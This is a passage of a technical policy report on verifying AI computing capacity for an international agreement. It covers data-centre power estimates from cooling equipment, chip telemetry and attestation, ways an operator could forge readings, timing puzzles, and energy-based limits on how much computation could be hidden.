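| Omaha building | Estimated opening | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 |
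| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 |

A meter accurate to 1% would measure each building's power to within 0.8 MW but would not show the tenfold difference in computing capacity between the first building and the last. An operator could also multiply a building's capacity without using more electricity by replacing old chips with new ones.

The projections are uncertain. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the five buildings to reach about 320,000 H100-equivalents. By September, it had nearly tripled that estimate and pushed back the last building's expected opening by a year, which allows time for newer chips.

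Sites operating today also differ widely in computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* puts a Texas site with NVIDIA B300 chips at 202,000 H100-equivalents on 178 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. Even among the largest sites, one with more power can have less computing capacity. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, entries from October and November 2026 give OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, a fifth less IT power than Amazon's New Carlisle site but a quarter more computing capacity.

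A wrong guess about which chips a site uses can cause a large error in its estimated computing capacity, even when the power estimate is sound. On 6 November, Epoch AI revised the mix of chips it attributes to Huawei's Wuhu site. The estimated capacity fell from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while the estimated power barely changed, from 199 MW to 197 MW.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment and permits

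Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It then estimates their power mainly from the cooling equipment outside, so none of these site estimates depends on access to a meter. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and at AI sites the equipment that removes this heat is usually large enough to see from above.

Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and measure their size. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these features into cooling capacity:

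IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by peak PUE gives facility power. To estimate the number of chips from IT power, Epoch AI infers the likely chip model from the owner's known chip purchases and the building's opening date, then applies a version of the inverted formula. Where a company has disclosed the number and type of chips, the calculation can be reversed to check the cooling estimate.

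Air quality permits provide another check. Data centres in the United States normally need them for their backup diesel generators, and the permits list the number and size of these generators. Operators often size this backup to cover peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls short of that.

Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch AI reports near-perfect results in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on chip numbers, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Overall, it estimates that 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the 100 MW example, this uncertainty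 alone gives a range of 46,700 to 91,600 H100s.

One close match is at Omaha, where the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for a building with seven cooling towers, and the water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 MW. This confirms the cooling capacity but not the computing load, since Epoch AI now estimates only 79 MW of IT power for each Omaha building. At Abilene, estimates of facility power from six sources, including direct reports of power capacity, ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW.

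The method can fail when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external cooling. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and omits many sites below 100 MW.

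### The Horinger estimate

Horinger is a harder case because Cottier and Bye had to work out which buildings contained AI chips and which were running. They examined three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the North zone, which has far fewer cooling towers, and estimated 286 MW of IT capacity across four buildings in the other two zones.

Epoch AI then looked for signs of operation. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured "ghosts" around fan blades, which indicate that the fans were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. Epoch AI counted only about 76% of each building's capacity, to match the reported rack occupancy in the surrounding district, which left 170 MW for the three.

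Huawei's chip sales, with an assumed four-month delay before installation, suggested about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye checked this against supply and found that by August the site would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March. This makes the estimate plausible, but a disclosed chip count would be a much stronger test.

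A meter at Horinger would replace the cooling estimate and measure the power the buildings actually use, but it would narrow the capacity estimate only modestly. If the usual factor-of-1.4 power error applies, and the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, perfect knowledge of IT power would shrink the 90% interval from a fourfold range to about a threefold one. Most of the remaining uncertainty presumably comes from not knowing which chips are in the racks and how fast they are.

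## Chip identity and usage data from accelerator management systems

At Horinger, the main unknown was which chips were in the racks. Of the three signals, only management telemetry can show this, because accelerators report their identity to the servers that hold them. Operators already collect this data to find faulty hardware and idle capacity, so a declaration could use software that many of them run anyway.

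### From the sensor to the fleet database

Most NVIDIA boards measure power by passing the supply current through resistors of known value. A monitoring circuit measures the small voltage across the resistors, and the board's electronics convert the result to watts. For *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) took several cards apart and found this circuit on boards from the Kepler generation (2012) onward, except on some cheaper models. Cards without it estimate their power from how active their circuits are.

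The reading usually reaches the server through the driver, the software that lets the operating system control the chip. NVML then makes it available to other programs, such as nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that prints readings for a single server. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) also gets readings through NVML. It collects them from all the chips in a server and passes them to fleet-management software for the whole site or company.

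Administrators can also read chip data without going through the operating system. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small independent computer that monitors the hardware and runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if it is switched off. Administrators query it through Redfish, an industry standard with fields for a processor's model, serial number and power. A tenant normally cannot alter these readings, but the operator owns the controller and can install different firmware on it.

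Other chipmakers have equivalents of NVML and nvidia-smi. Huawei provides npu-smi for its Ascend chips, Intel has XPU Manager, and Google has tpu-info. AMD is replacing its rocm-smi tool with amd-smi, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026).

These tools do not all define a chip the same way. Software lists the two processor dies in AMD's MI250X package as separate devices, but the power reading covers the whole package. AMD's MI300A combines a CPU, a GPU and memory, and gives one power figure for all three. An international register would first need to define what counts as one chip, or it might count every MI250X twice.

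### Fields for identity and use

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the company's fleet-monitoring software collects. The software records each machine's description once, and again if something changes, but collects activity and health readings continuously. The table groups the fields by their possible use in a declaration and includes a few activity readings from NVML.

| Kind of field | Examples | Use in a declaration |
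|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Serial number, universally unique identifier (UUID) | One entry per chip |
| Chip type | Product name, architecture, memory size | Chip model, and from it peak capacity |
| Position | Machine UUID, bus ID, board ID | Groups chips into servers |
| Network | Host name, private and public IP addresses | A clue to the site, but no street address |
| Firmware and software | Firmware, driver and operating system versions | Baseline for detecting changes |
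| Activity | Power, utilisation, memory in use, clock speeds | How busy the chip is |
| Health | Memory errors, slowdowns caused by heat or power limits | Explains unusual readings |

The serial number matches the one printed on the board, so an inspector can compare the list with the hardware, as Shavit's sampling scheme requires. However, NVML defines the serial number as the board's, so chips on the same board can share one. The UUID distinguishes these chips, so the register should record both the serial number and the UUID.

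The activity fields are much less specific. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from nine NVML readings taken once a second: chip utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host. None of these identifies the program, the user or the purpose of the work. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chips, whereas they report that an earlier scheme using a detailed profiling tool added 1,200% to 5,300% to running time.

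### How accurate the built-in power sensor is

Power sensor errors affect estimates of what the chips did, but not the chip count, which depends only on identities. Yang and colleagues ran controlled loads on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked the built-in readings against an external meter. The error was about ±5%, which would be ±35 watts on a 700-watt chip, whereas NVIDIA's documentation at the time specified ±5 watts. More recent NVIDIA documentation also gives ±5%, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*.

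Yang and colleagues also found that the sensor on the A100 and H100 measures power only 25% of the time. Repeated runs of the same short program on an A100 produced readings from 80 to 200 watts. Suppose a sensor measures for 25 milliseconds out of every 100, and a chip alternates between 700 watts for 25 milliseconds and 300 watts for 75. The true average is 400 watts, but the sensor could report 700 or 300, depending on how the two cycles line up. Real workloads rarely stay synchronized with the sensor for long, so the error should shrink when readings are averaged over an hour. Yang and colleagues reduced the error in their energy figures by an average of 35% by using better measurement practices.

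Software averaging hides more detail. On recent NVIDIA chips, the standard power reading is an average over one second, which would hide most of the power variation within a training cycle of about that length. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that NVIDIA added an instantaneous reading in 2023. AMD's tool provides power and energy values every millisecond on the MI250X and MI300A, but the power value is also an average, and AMD does not document the period it covers.

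Much of the newer work checks the sensors on only a few devices. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) compares sensor readings with wall power on two devices, and Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to check one desktop card. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) warns that NVIDIA's power measurements vary significantly between GPU models, so a calibration for one chip may not suit another. PowerSensor3 found only a few studies of AMD's sensors.

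At a large site, the total error depends on whether these errors are independent. If every sensor read 5% low, the total for 1,000 H100s at full load would be 35 kW too low. If the errors were random and independent, they would almost cancel, leaving around 1 kW. A verifier comparing the chips' total with an outside meter would need to know which case applied.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

The nearest thing to an automatic chip register in 2026 is NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, a free service for owners, operators and cloud tenants. The operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA, the agent gathers readings through DCGM and other tools and sends them to the company's cloud service, where the customer can see all enrolled machines on one dashboard. The agent's code is public, and the agent cannot change the server's configuration.

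NVIDIA's example settings collect activity readings every two minutes and an inventory every five minutes. The inventory is far more current than the 90-day updates in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but the activity readings would be too infrequent to show a one-second training cycle.

NVIDIA presented the software in 2025 as an optional tool for customers. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Customers are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers US export controls. NVIDIA will also continue to check customers' sites in person after shipment.

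The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If all were H100s, they would need about 150 MW, the load of one large data centre, at the 1,529 watts per chip used earlier. Coverage will grow under the new requirement, but that requirement comes from a seller's conditions and US export policy, so an agreement between states would need its own legal basis.

NVIDIA's announcement does not explain how the service checks location, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that it uses server telemetry and communication delays. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives over fibre within 10 milliseconds of the request must be within about 1,000 km of the server that sent it. That might place the chip in the right region, but not in a particular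 building. The method also works only if the reply must come from the chip itself, because otherwise a computer closer to the server could reply in its place.

The site labels in the dashboard are weaker evidence. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that the groups for machines and locations start as "Unassigned" and that users fill them in. The site field would therefore repeat the operator's declaration unless the service also checked the location independently.

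### Turning serial numbers into an inventory

Each agent sends the identities of the chips in its server, and the register removes duplicates. The register then looks up each chip model's peak rate, adds up the capacity at each site, and compares the result with the previous list. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* describes an export that already covers part of this procedure. The export includes the date each machine joined the service and, where relevant, the date it left.

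Suppose the hypothetical site's 1,000 H100s are in 125 servers of eight. Two servers are off for repair, the operator never enrolled a third, and the landlord and tenant have both enrolled one of the others. That day's reports contain 984 entries, which cover 976 chips after duplicates are removed. The list is 97.6% complete, but the 24 missing chips exceed the draft treaty's 16-chip cut-off for a declarable cluster.

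Several ordinary events can distort the count:

- **Chips switched off.** The agent cannot run while its server is off. The management controller may still hold the last inventory, but an old entry does not show that the chip is still there.
- **Chips removed.** An export may record when a machine left the service but not where its chips went. They could be in a repair shop, a warehouse or another country.
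- **Chips shared between virtual machines.** Operators can divide some NVIDIA chips into as many as seven parts, each with its own UUID. A register that collected reports from inside tenants' virtual machines might count one chip seven times. Counting from the host avoids this.
- **Chips reported twice.** A repaired chip may reappear in another server while its old record is still active. Matching serial numbers and UUIDs solves this, provided that each identity is genuine.
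- **Chips never connected.** A chip in a box, or in a server without an agent, never enters the list.

Because of these gaps, the register should keep listing a chip after it stops reporting. It could mark the chip as missing and count it until an inspector finds it or certifies its destruction. The draft treaty's rule on broken and surplus chips is similar.

To find chips that never connected, the verifier needs a list from outside the site. The manufacturer's shipping records could provide one, since they should contain the serial numbers sent to each buyer. If NVIDIA had shipped 1,000 chips to the example site and only 976 were reporting, the verifier would know which 24 to look for. Unconnected chips that came from smugglers or an undeclared factory would still be missing from both the telemetry and the manufacturer's records for the site.

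The operator also controls enrolment. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes commands for enrolling a machine and for removing it, and a removed machine stops sending data to the service. This is sensible for ordinary fleet management, because companies retire servers and change suppliers. A treaty would need to make continued enrolment a legal duty and treat an unexplained gap in reporting as grounds for inspection.

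### Forged and replayed readings

The faults listed so far are accidental. An operator that wants to mislead can introduce far more, because it controls the software that handles the readings. It could invent readings, replay old readings from permitted work while the chips do something else, or leave chips out.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log that would preserve the original readings.

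Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two possible adversaries. A cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the host, so the cloud provider can read the counters without the tenant's help. A hardware operator controls the entire software stack. A treaty verifier would mostly face hardware operators, and possibly a government that could order a cloud provider to cooperate.

They recognise training successfully, but assume that the readings are genuine. To guard against a hardware operator who might falsify the readings, they call for three safeguards, all of which need hardware support.

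The monitoring software must receive each value through a tamper-resistant path, from a source that the operator cannot change. Rahman and Tajdari suggest a protected area at the boundary of the chip's firmware, or a path consisting only of firmware that the chip has verified. Without either, an operator who controls the driver can substitute its own numbers.

Fleet Intelligence can request measurements of a chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's attestation service compares these measurements with the values it expects from genuine firmware and returns a pass or fail. This check runs daily or on demand, but only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can therefore monitor the H100s at the example site but cannot attest them.

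A pass is good evidence that a genuine chip with approved firmware answered the request. NVIDIA does not describe a comparable signature for power, memory or utilisation readings, so the operator's software could still alter them after they leave the chip. The sensor's analogue measuring circuit also needs protection, because signing a false reading would not correct it. Yang and colleagues mention overclocking enthusiasts who have physically altered this circuit to get past a card's power limit.

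**An authenticated channel.** Each reading must carry a signature from a key held in the hardware, so that the operator cannot replace the reading on its way to the verifier. The verifier must also be able to tell new readings from old ones, which it can do by sending a nonce (a random number) with each request. The chip includes the nonce in its signed reply, so an earlier recording would contain the wrong number. Rahman and Tajdari also call for limits on how often the system can answer requests.

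Fleet Intelligence encrypts its connection, and each agent uses credentials to prove that it belongs to an enrolled customer. These measures protect the data from outsiders. But the agent keeps the credentials on the operator's server, so they do not show which chip produced a reading or whether the operator changed the reading before sending it.

Customers can also download a signed inventory. A valid signature proves that NVIDIA's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the service could have received false readings before signing it. Existing signatures therefore protect the firmware check and the finished report, but not the usage readings collected in between, which depend on the operator's software.

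The verifier must know that the approved monitoring software is running. Rahman and Tajdari also apply this requirement to the code that processes the readings and the model that classifies them, since an operator could otherwise install a version that labels all work as inference.

NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so governments can inspect it, but publication doesn't prove which version a particular server is running. Many servers can check signed software as they start, and some processors can run a program in a protected area and attest to its contents. Monfared and colleagues list several successful attacks on such protected areas, including a low-cost one in 2025 that reads data from a server's memory connections. NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its confidential computing mode is meant to resist, and a state that owns the building would have plenty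 of time to attempt them.

None of the three safeguards fully exists for ordinary usage readings. The main missing component is a chip that signs its own counters together with a fresh nonce, ideally with totals that the host cannot reset. Rahman and Tajdari leave this problem to hardware security researchers. A party to the agreement might also object to NVIDIA holding the root keys and running the attestation service, because the company is subject to US law.

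A declaration limited to chip identities would need less new hardware. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, a verifier could in principle send its own nonce and check the signed reply. An operator that had secretly sold 100 chips could not forge their replies. It could still relay requests to the chips at their new location, so measuring the reply delay would be useful. Like Shavit's sampling, attestation would not expose chips that the operator had never declared.

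### Measurements that trust neither the host nor the chip

Monfared and colleagues use a verifier that sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and times the response, instead of relying on the counters. Other work on the same chip competes for its resources and delays the answer. The response time is harder to fake than a utilisation reading, because the operator cannot easily solve a demanding puzzle faster than the hardware allows.

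They built four tests, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the chip:

- **A search puzzle** requires the chip to try many inputs until one produces a suitable result. Its use of memory makes the work hard to transfer to other kinds of hardware. The time varies with luck, so the verifier needs many trials.
- **A sequential puzzle** contains a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the previous result. Its timing is much more consistent.
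- **A matrix puzzle** uses the chip's tensor cores, the specialised circuits that perform most AI arithmetic.
- **A memory test** fills much of the chip's memory with random data. The verifier later asks for an answer that depends on that data, at a moment that the operator cannot predict.

Monfared and colleagues tested the first two puzzles on an NVIDIA T4, an older and much smaller chip, and the matrix puzzle and memory test on an H100. In the search and matrix tests, larger language models running on the same chip caused longer delays. Competing work also affected the sequential puzzle.

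The memory test gave the clearest result. A 60 GB block of test data filled most of the H100's memory. Moving the data to the server's main memory delayed the response by more than 350 milliseconds, and the two sets of timings were easy to tell apart. A language model with 72 billion parameters forced some of the data out and caused a visible delay, while smaller models left it in place.

All four tests interfere with a chip's other work. Over ten minutes, the three puzzles increased power use and slowed the language model running alongside them. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it left only about 20 GB of an 80 GB chip for other work. It would suit chips that an operator has declared idle better than chips that serve large models every day.

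The tests also measure competition for resources without identifying the purpose of the competing work. The competing workloads in the experiments were language models running inference, although Rahman and Tajdari cite the research as a study of detecting training. A permitted model could delay a puzzle as much as a prohibited one. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and report no false-alarm or missed-detection rates, so it is unclear how often a verifier would wrongly accuse an honest operator.

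The method could help check chip models in the inventory. Different GPU models produce slightly different rounding errors in the same calculation, and these errors form a recognisable fingerprint. Chips of the same model share that fingerprint, so it cannot replace a serial number.

A verifier might also send a puzzle to every declared chip at once. If each puzzle needed a full H100 to finish on time, 1,000 correct answers by the deadline would suggest that at least 1,000 H100s were available. Monfared and colleagues did not test this at scale. Identical chips in another building could also supply some of the answers, unless the network delay revealed them.

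## How much computation an energy reading allows

A verifier that trusts neither the server nor the chip can measure electricity outside both. Baker and colleagues proposed converting that measurement into a limit on the number of operations, arguing that every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how much computation an operator could hide within that limit.

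The argument assumes that every operation uses energy, that the meter captures all the electricity, and that the verifier knows both the chip's overhead and the least energy an operation can use. Physics supports the first assumption, because transistors use energy each time they switch. Kimpson and colleagues also assume a perfect meter that nobody can tamper with. The difficulties come from the overhead and, above all, from the energy used per operation, which varies so much that very different amounts of work can produce the same reading.

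Engineers measure the energy per operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. At 1 pJ each, a trillion operations a second use 1 watt. The most efficient operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured on an NVIDIA A100 used about 0.51 pJ each. If 60 of the chip's 400 watts go to overhead, the other 340 could power 667 trillion such operations a second. The chip's published peak is 624 trillion, so at full power the energy limit allows more computation than the chip can perform.

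### Why the energy per operation varies

A chip's power at any moment has two parts:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power a chip draws whether or not it is computing, such as the power lost to current leaking through its transistors. *Energy Calculus* (2026) points out that, because of overhead, a GPU at 10% utilisation uses more than 10% of its peak power. Clock speed does not directly affect the energy per operation. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock increases operations per second and power in the same proportion.

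Number format has the largest effect. A format sets how many bits represent each number, and arithmetic on longer numbers switches more circuits. Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices on an A100 in five formats and found that a 32-bit operation took about 13.5 times as much energy as an 8-bit one. Some newer chips also handle 4-bit numbers. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that one Blackwell chip drew 16.75 watts for 4-bit arithmetic and about 46 watts for 8-bit.

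Energy use also depends on the values of the data, probably because circuits use energy when bits change between 0 and 1. Multiplying random numbers changes many more bits than multiplying zeros. In the A100 tests, the data that took the most energy to process typically took 1.88 times as much as the data that took the least. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, 2024) reports power differences of up to 38% on an A100 when only the contents of the matrices changed. The running time stayed the same, so timing the job would not have revealed the change. The trends were similar on the older V100 and the newer H100.

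*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra et al., 2022) found a larger effect with 64-bit numbers. Computations on random values drew 67% more average power than those on fixed values and ran about 4% slower, according to the summary in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026).

Fetching data can take far more energy than arithmetic. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses values of 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation on an H100 and 11.68 pJ for each bit moved from the chip's main memory. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as 359 operations. On an A100, Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage*, measured 2,090 pJ to read 32 bytes from main memory and 82 pJ from a small memory beside the processing circuits. Large matrix multiplications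 reuse each number many times, so they spend less energy on fetching per operation. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, keeping the data nearby changed the energy per operation by only 4%, but they expect a much bigger effect in programs that reuse data less.

Energy per operation also rises with the square of the supply voltage. Chips raise their voltage to run at higher clock speeds and lower it to save power, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. They could not test the estimate because the cluster they used did not let them fix the clock speed. *GreenLLM* (2025) reports that an A100 processing prompts for a language model used the least energy at about 1 GHz, well below its maximum of 1.41 GHz. An operator can therefore do the same work with less energy by adjusting the clock speed.

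The A100's energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, a factor of 25, depending on the combination of format, data and memory location. A kilojoule of electricity could therefore represent anywhere from about 51 trillion to 1,270 trillion operations.

The conversion works much better when the operator cooperates. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) predicted the energy use of AI calculations on NVIDIA's B200. Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9% and a maximum of 25%. Their own model, which also accounts for voltage and data movement, reduced the average error to 0.69%. But it must be calibrated separately for each card, and it needs detailed activity counts from the chip, which an operator could falsify.

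### Two limits on hidden work

Suppose that an operator declares some work, and the verifier has separately confirmed that it ran in the declared number format. Any hidden work uses additional energy. The verifier will object only if the total exceeds the most that the declared work and the overhead could honestly have used. If they actually used less, the difference is available for hidden work:

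energy limit = (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Each range is the highest possible value minus the lowest.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Even at the peak rate, the declared work occupies part of the period, and the hidden work must fit into the rest:

time limit = remaining time × peak rate for the hidden work

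Hidden work cannot exceed either limit, so the smaller one applies. Kimpson and colleagues divide that limit by the number of operations the chip could perform in the declared format over the whole period, and call the result β. The meter reading cannot rule out hidden computation up to this fraction of the chip's declared-format capacity. If β is 0.5, the operator could have hidden as many operations as the chip can perform in the declared format in half the period.

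More declared work raises the energy limit, because the uncertainty about the energy it uses grows with the number of operations. But more declared work also leaves less time for anything else. β is therefore highest at some intermediate level of declared work, and the operator can choose that level.

### The figures for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues used 16-bit matrix multiplications as the declared work. Each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, depending on the data and where it was stored. To estimate the overhead, they took 25 readings of an idle card in states from cold to just after heavy work, which ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. After a 5% allowance for sensor error in each direction, the range of possible overhead was 41.2 watts wide.

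How much work an operator could hide depends on the energy that each extra operation adds. Dividing a chip's total energy by its operations would overstate this figure, because the total includes overhead that the chip would draw anyway. Kimpson and colleagues instead ran a fixed 16-bit job that kept the chip busy for 30% of a ten-second period, then repeated it with increasing amounts of extra work on zeros. Energy rose linearly, by 0.53 pJ for each extra 8-bit operation and 0.77 pJ for each extra 16-bit operation. They used the lower ends of the 95% confidence ranges, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, to avoid underestimating what an operator could hide.

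The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format and 624 trillion in 8-bit. Hidden 8-bit work can therefore run at twice the peak rate of the declared work, a capacity ratio of 2. If *h* is the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses, the limits as fractions of that capacity are:

energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) = 2.14*h* + 0.26

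time limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

| Declared utilisation (*h*) | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The worst case is at 42% utilisation, where the two limits meet and β is 1.16. An honest operator could easily be close to this point. The 40% utilisation in the earlier 1,000-chip example would give a β of 1.11.

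β can exceed 1 because its unit is the chip's capacity in the declared format. At 42% utilisation, 58% of the time is free. Hidden 8-bit work at twice the rate could then complete 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could perform in 16-bit format over the whole period. If the hidden work also had to be 16-bit, the worst case would fall to 0.66.

At the worst point, two very different explanations fit the same average reading:

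| | Honest operator | Operator hiding work |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work, 131 trillion operations a second | 287.5 W | 144.4 W |
| Hidden work, 361 trillion operations a second | None | 184.3 W |
| Overhead | 101.0 W | 59.8 W |
| Meter reading | 388.5 W | 388.5 W |

Even a chip that the operator declares idle could be using 26% of its capacity, because the verifier does not know how much of the reading is overhead. The draft treaty's fallback, switching chips off, avoids this problem because a chip without power has no overhead.

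### The matched-energy experiment

A β of 1.16 may not be achievable in practice. The calculation assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all use their minimum energy at the same time, which might not be possible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a second A100 to test how much work they could actually hide.

The experiment compared pairs of ten-second runs in which the chip performed the same amount of declared 16-bit work. The honest run used data that made this work consume a lot of energy. The other run used data that required less energy, and it used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. This second run passed if its total energy stayed below the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations.

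Runs passed with hidden work equal to 0.19 of the chip's capacity at 10% declared utilisation, 0.29 at 15% and 0.41 at 21.6%. At 10%, the runs with hidden work used slightly less energy than the honest runs, averaging 1,279 joules compared with 1,291. At 21.6%, the formula gives a β of 0.72, and the experiment reached a little over half of that.

Above about 24% utilisation, the work no longer fitted into ten seconds because the test programs ran more slowly than the published peak rates. Using the measured rates would lower the worst-case β from 1.16 to 0.91, but Kimpson and colleagues keep the published rates because an operator might have faster software. For a verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format, they put the true worst-case β between 0.41 and 1.16.

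The hidden operations in this experiment used about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. Useful computation takes more energy, so an operator running a real model might not be able to hide as many operations.

### What further checks would achieve

The formula also shows which additional information would help. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

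| Added check or assumption | Condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| Meter and confirmed number format | The declared work really ran in that format | 1.16 |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work | It knows the operator's clock speed and memory use, and its own hardware gives nearly the same energy per operation | 0.34 |
| Hidden work is useful | It costs at least as much energy as the model layers tested | 0.071 |
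| Overhead is that of a working chip | A program and its data stay loaded throughout | 0.059 |

In a re-run, the operator supplies enough information for the verifier to repeat the declared work and measure its energy use. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, which would ideally report only whether the work matched. They warn that the data centre could be hard to secure, and that the operator's information might be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

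Re-running replaces the wide range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ with a measured value. That leaves the difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's, which Kimpson and colleagues assume to be 0.05 pJ. Their measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which would give a β of 0.29 to 0.32. They use a difference of 0.2 pJ to represent chips from different manufacturers, which would give a β of about 0.54.

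Other research suggests that such differences could be substantial. *EnergAIzer* (2026) used measurements from A100-generation chips to predict the power of two newer models, with errors of 6.7% for the H100 and 12.7% for the L40S. For work that uses 2 pJ per operation, a 10% error would be 0.2 pJ. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) found that performance also varied between chips of the same model, by 8% on average within large clusters and by up to 22%.

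The verifier cannot meet the clock condition today. It needs the operator's clock speed to work out the voltage. Without it, the operator could run the declared work at a more efficient voltage than the verifier assumed and use the saved energy for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that β would then stay near 1, so re-running would achieve almost nothing. They suggest that chips could sign their clock readings, facilities could lock their clocks, or an antenna beside the rack could detect the clock's radio emissions. None of these methods is ready for use, so 0.34 and both lower figures are not yet achievable.

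The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the operator that no instrument checks. Operations on zeros produce nothing useful, so Kimpson and colleagues measured a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, running in 8-bit format on real text. The lower-energy of the two configurations they tested added at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times the figure for zeros. They do not claim that all useful computation uses this much energy.

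This assumption accounts for much of the improvement. With 2.53 pJ and no re-running, the formula gives a β of about 0.40, although an unknown clock speed could raise it.

The last step excludes overhead readings from a cold card, since a chip working throughout the period cannot be cold. This reduces the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. A trusted measurement of the overhead would halve β again, to 0.030.

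A verifier might also assume that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, which would lower β to 0.66 without a re-run and 0.23 with one. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable because they think training a frontier model in 8-bit integer format is unworkable. The assumption is less safe for other low-precision formats. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit floating-point format, with results close to those of 8-bit floating-point training.

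That run took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 72% of the draft treaty's prohibition threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. It is less clear whether the method works for the largest models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several versions of the method, but only on medium-sized models.

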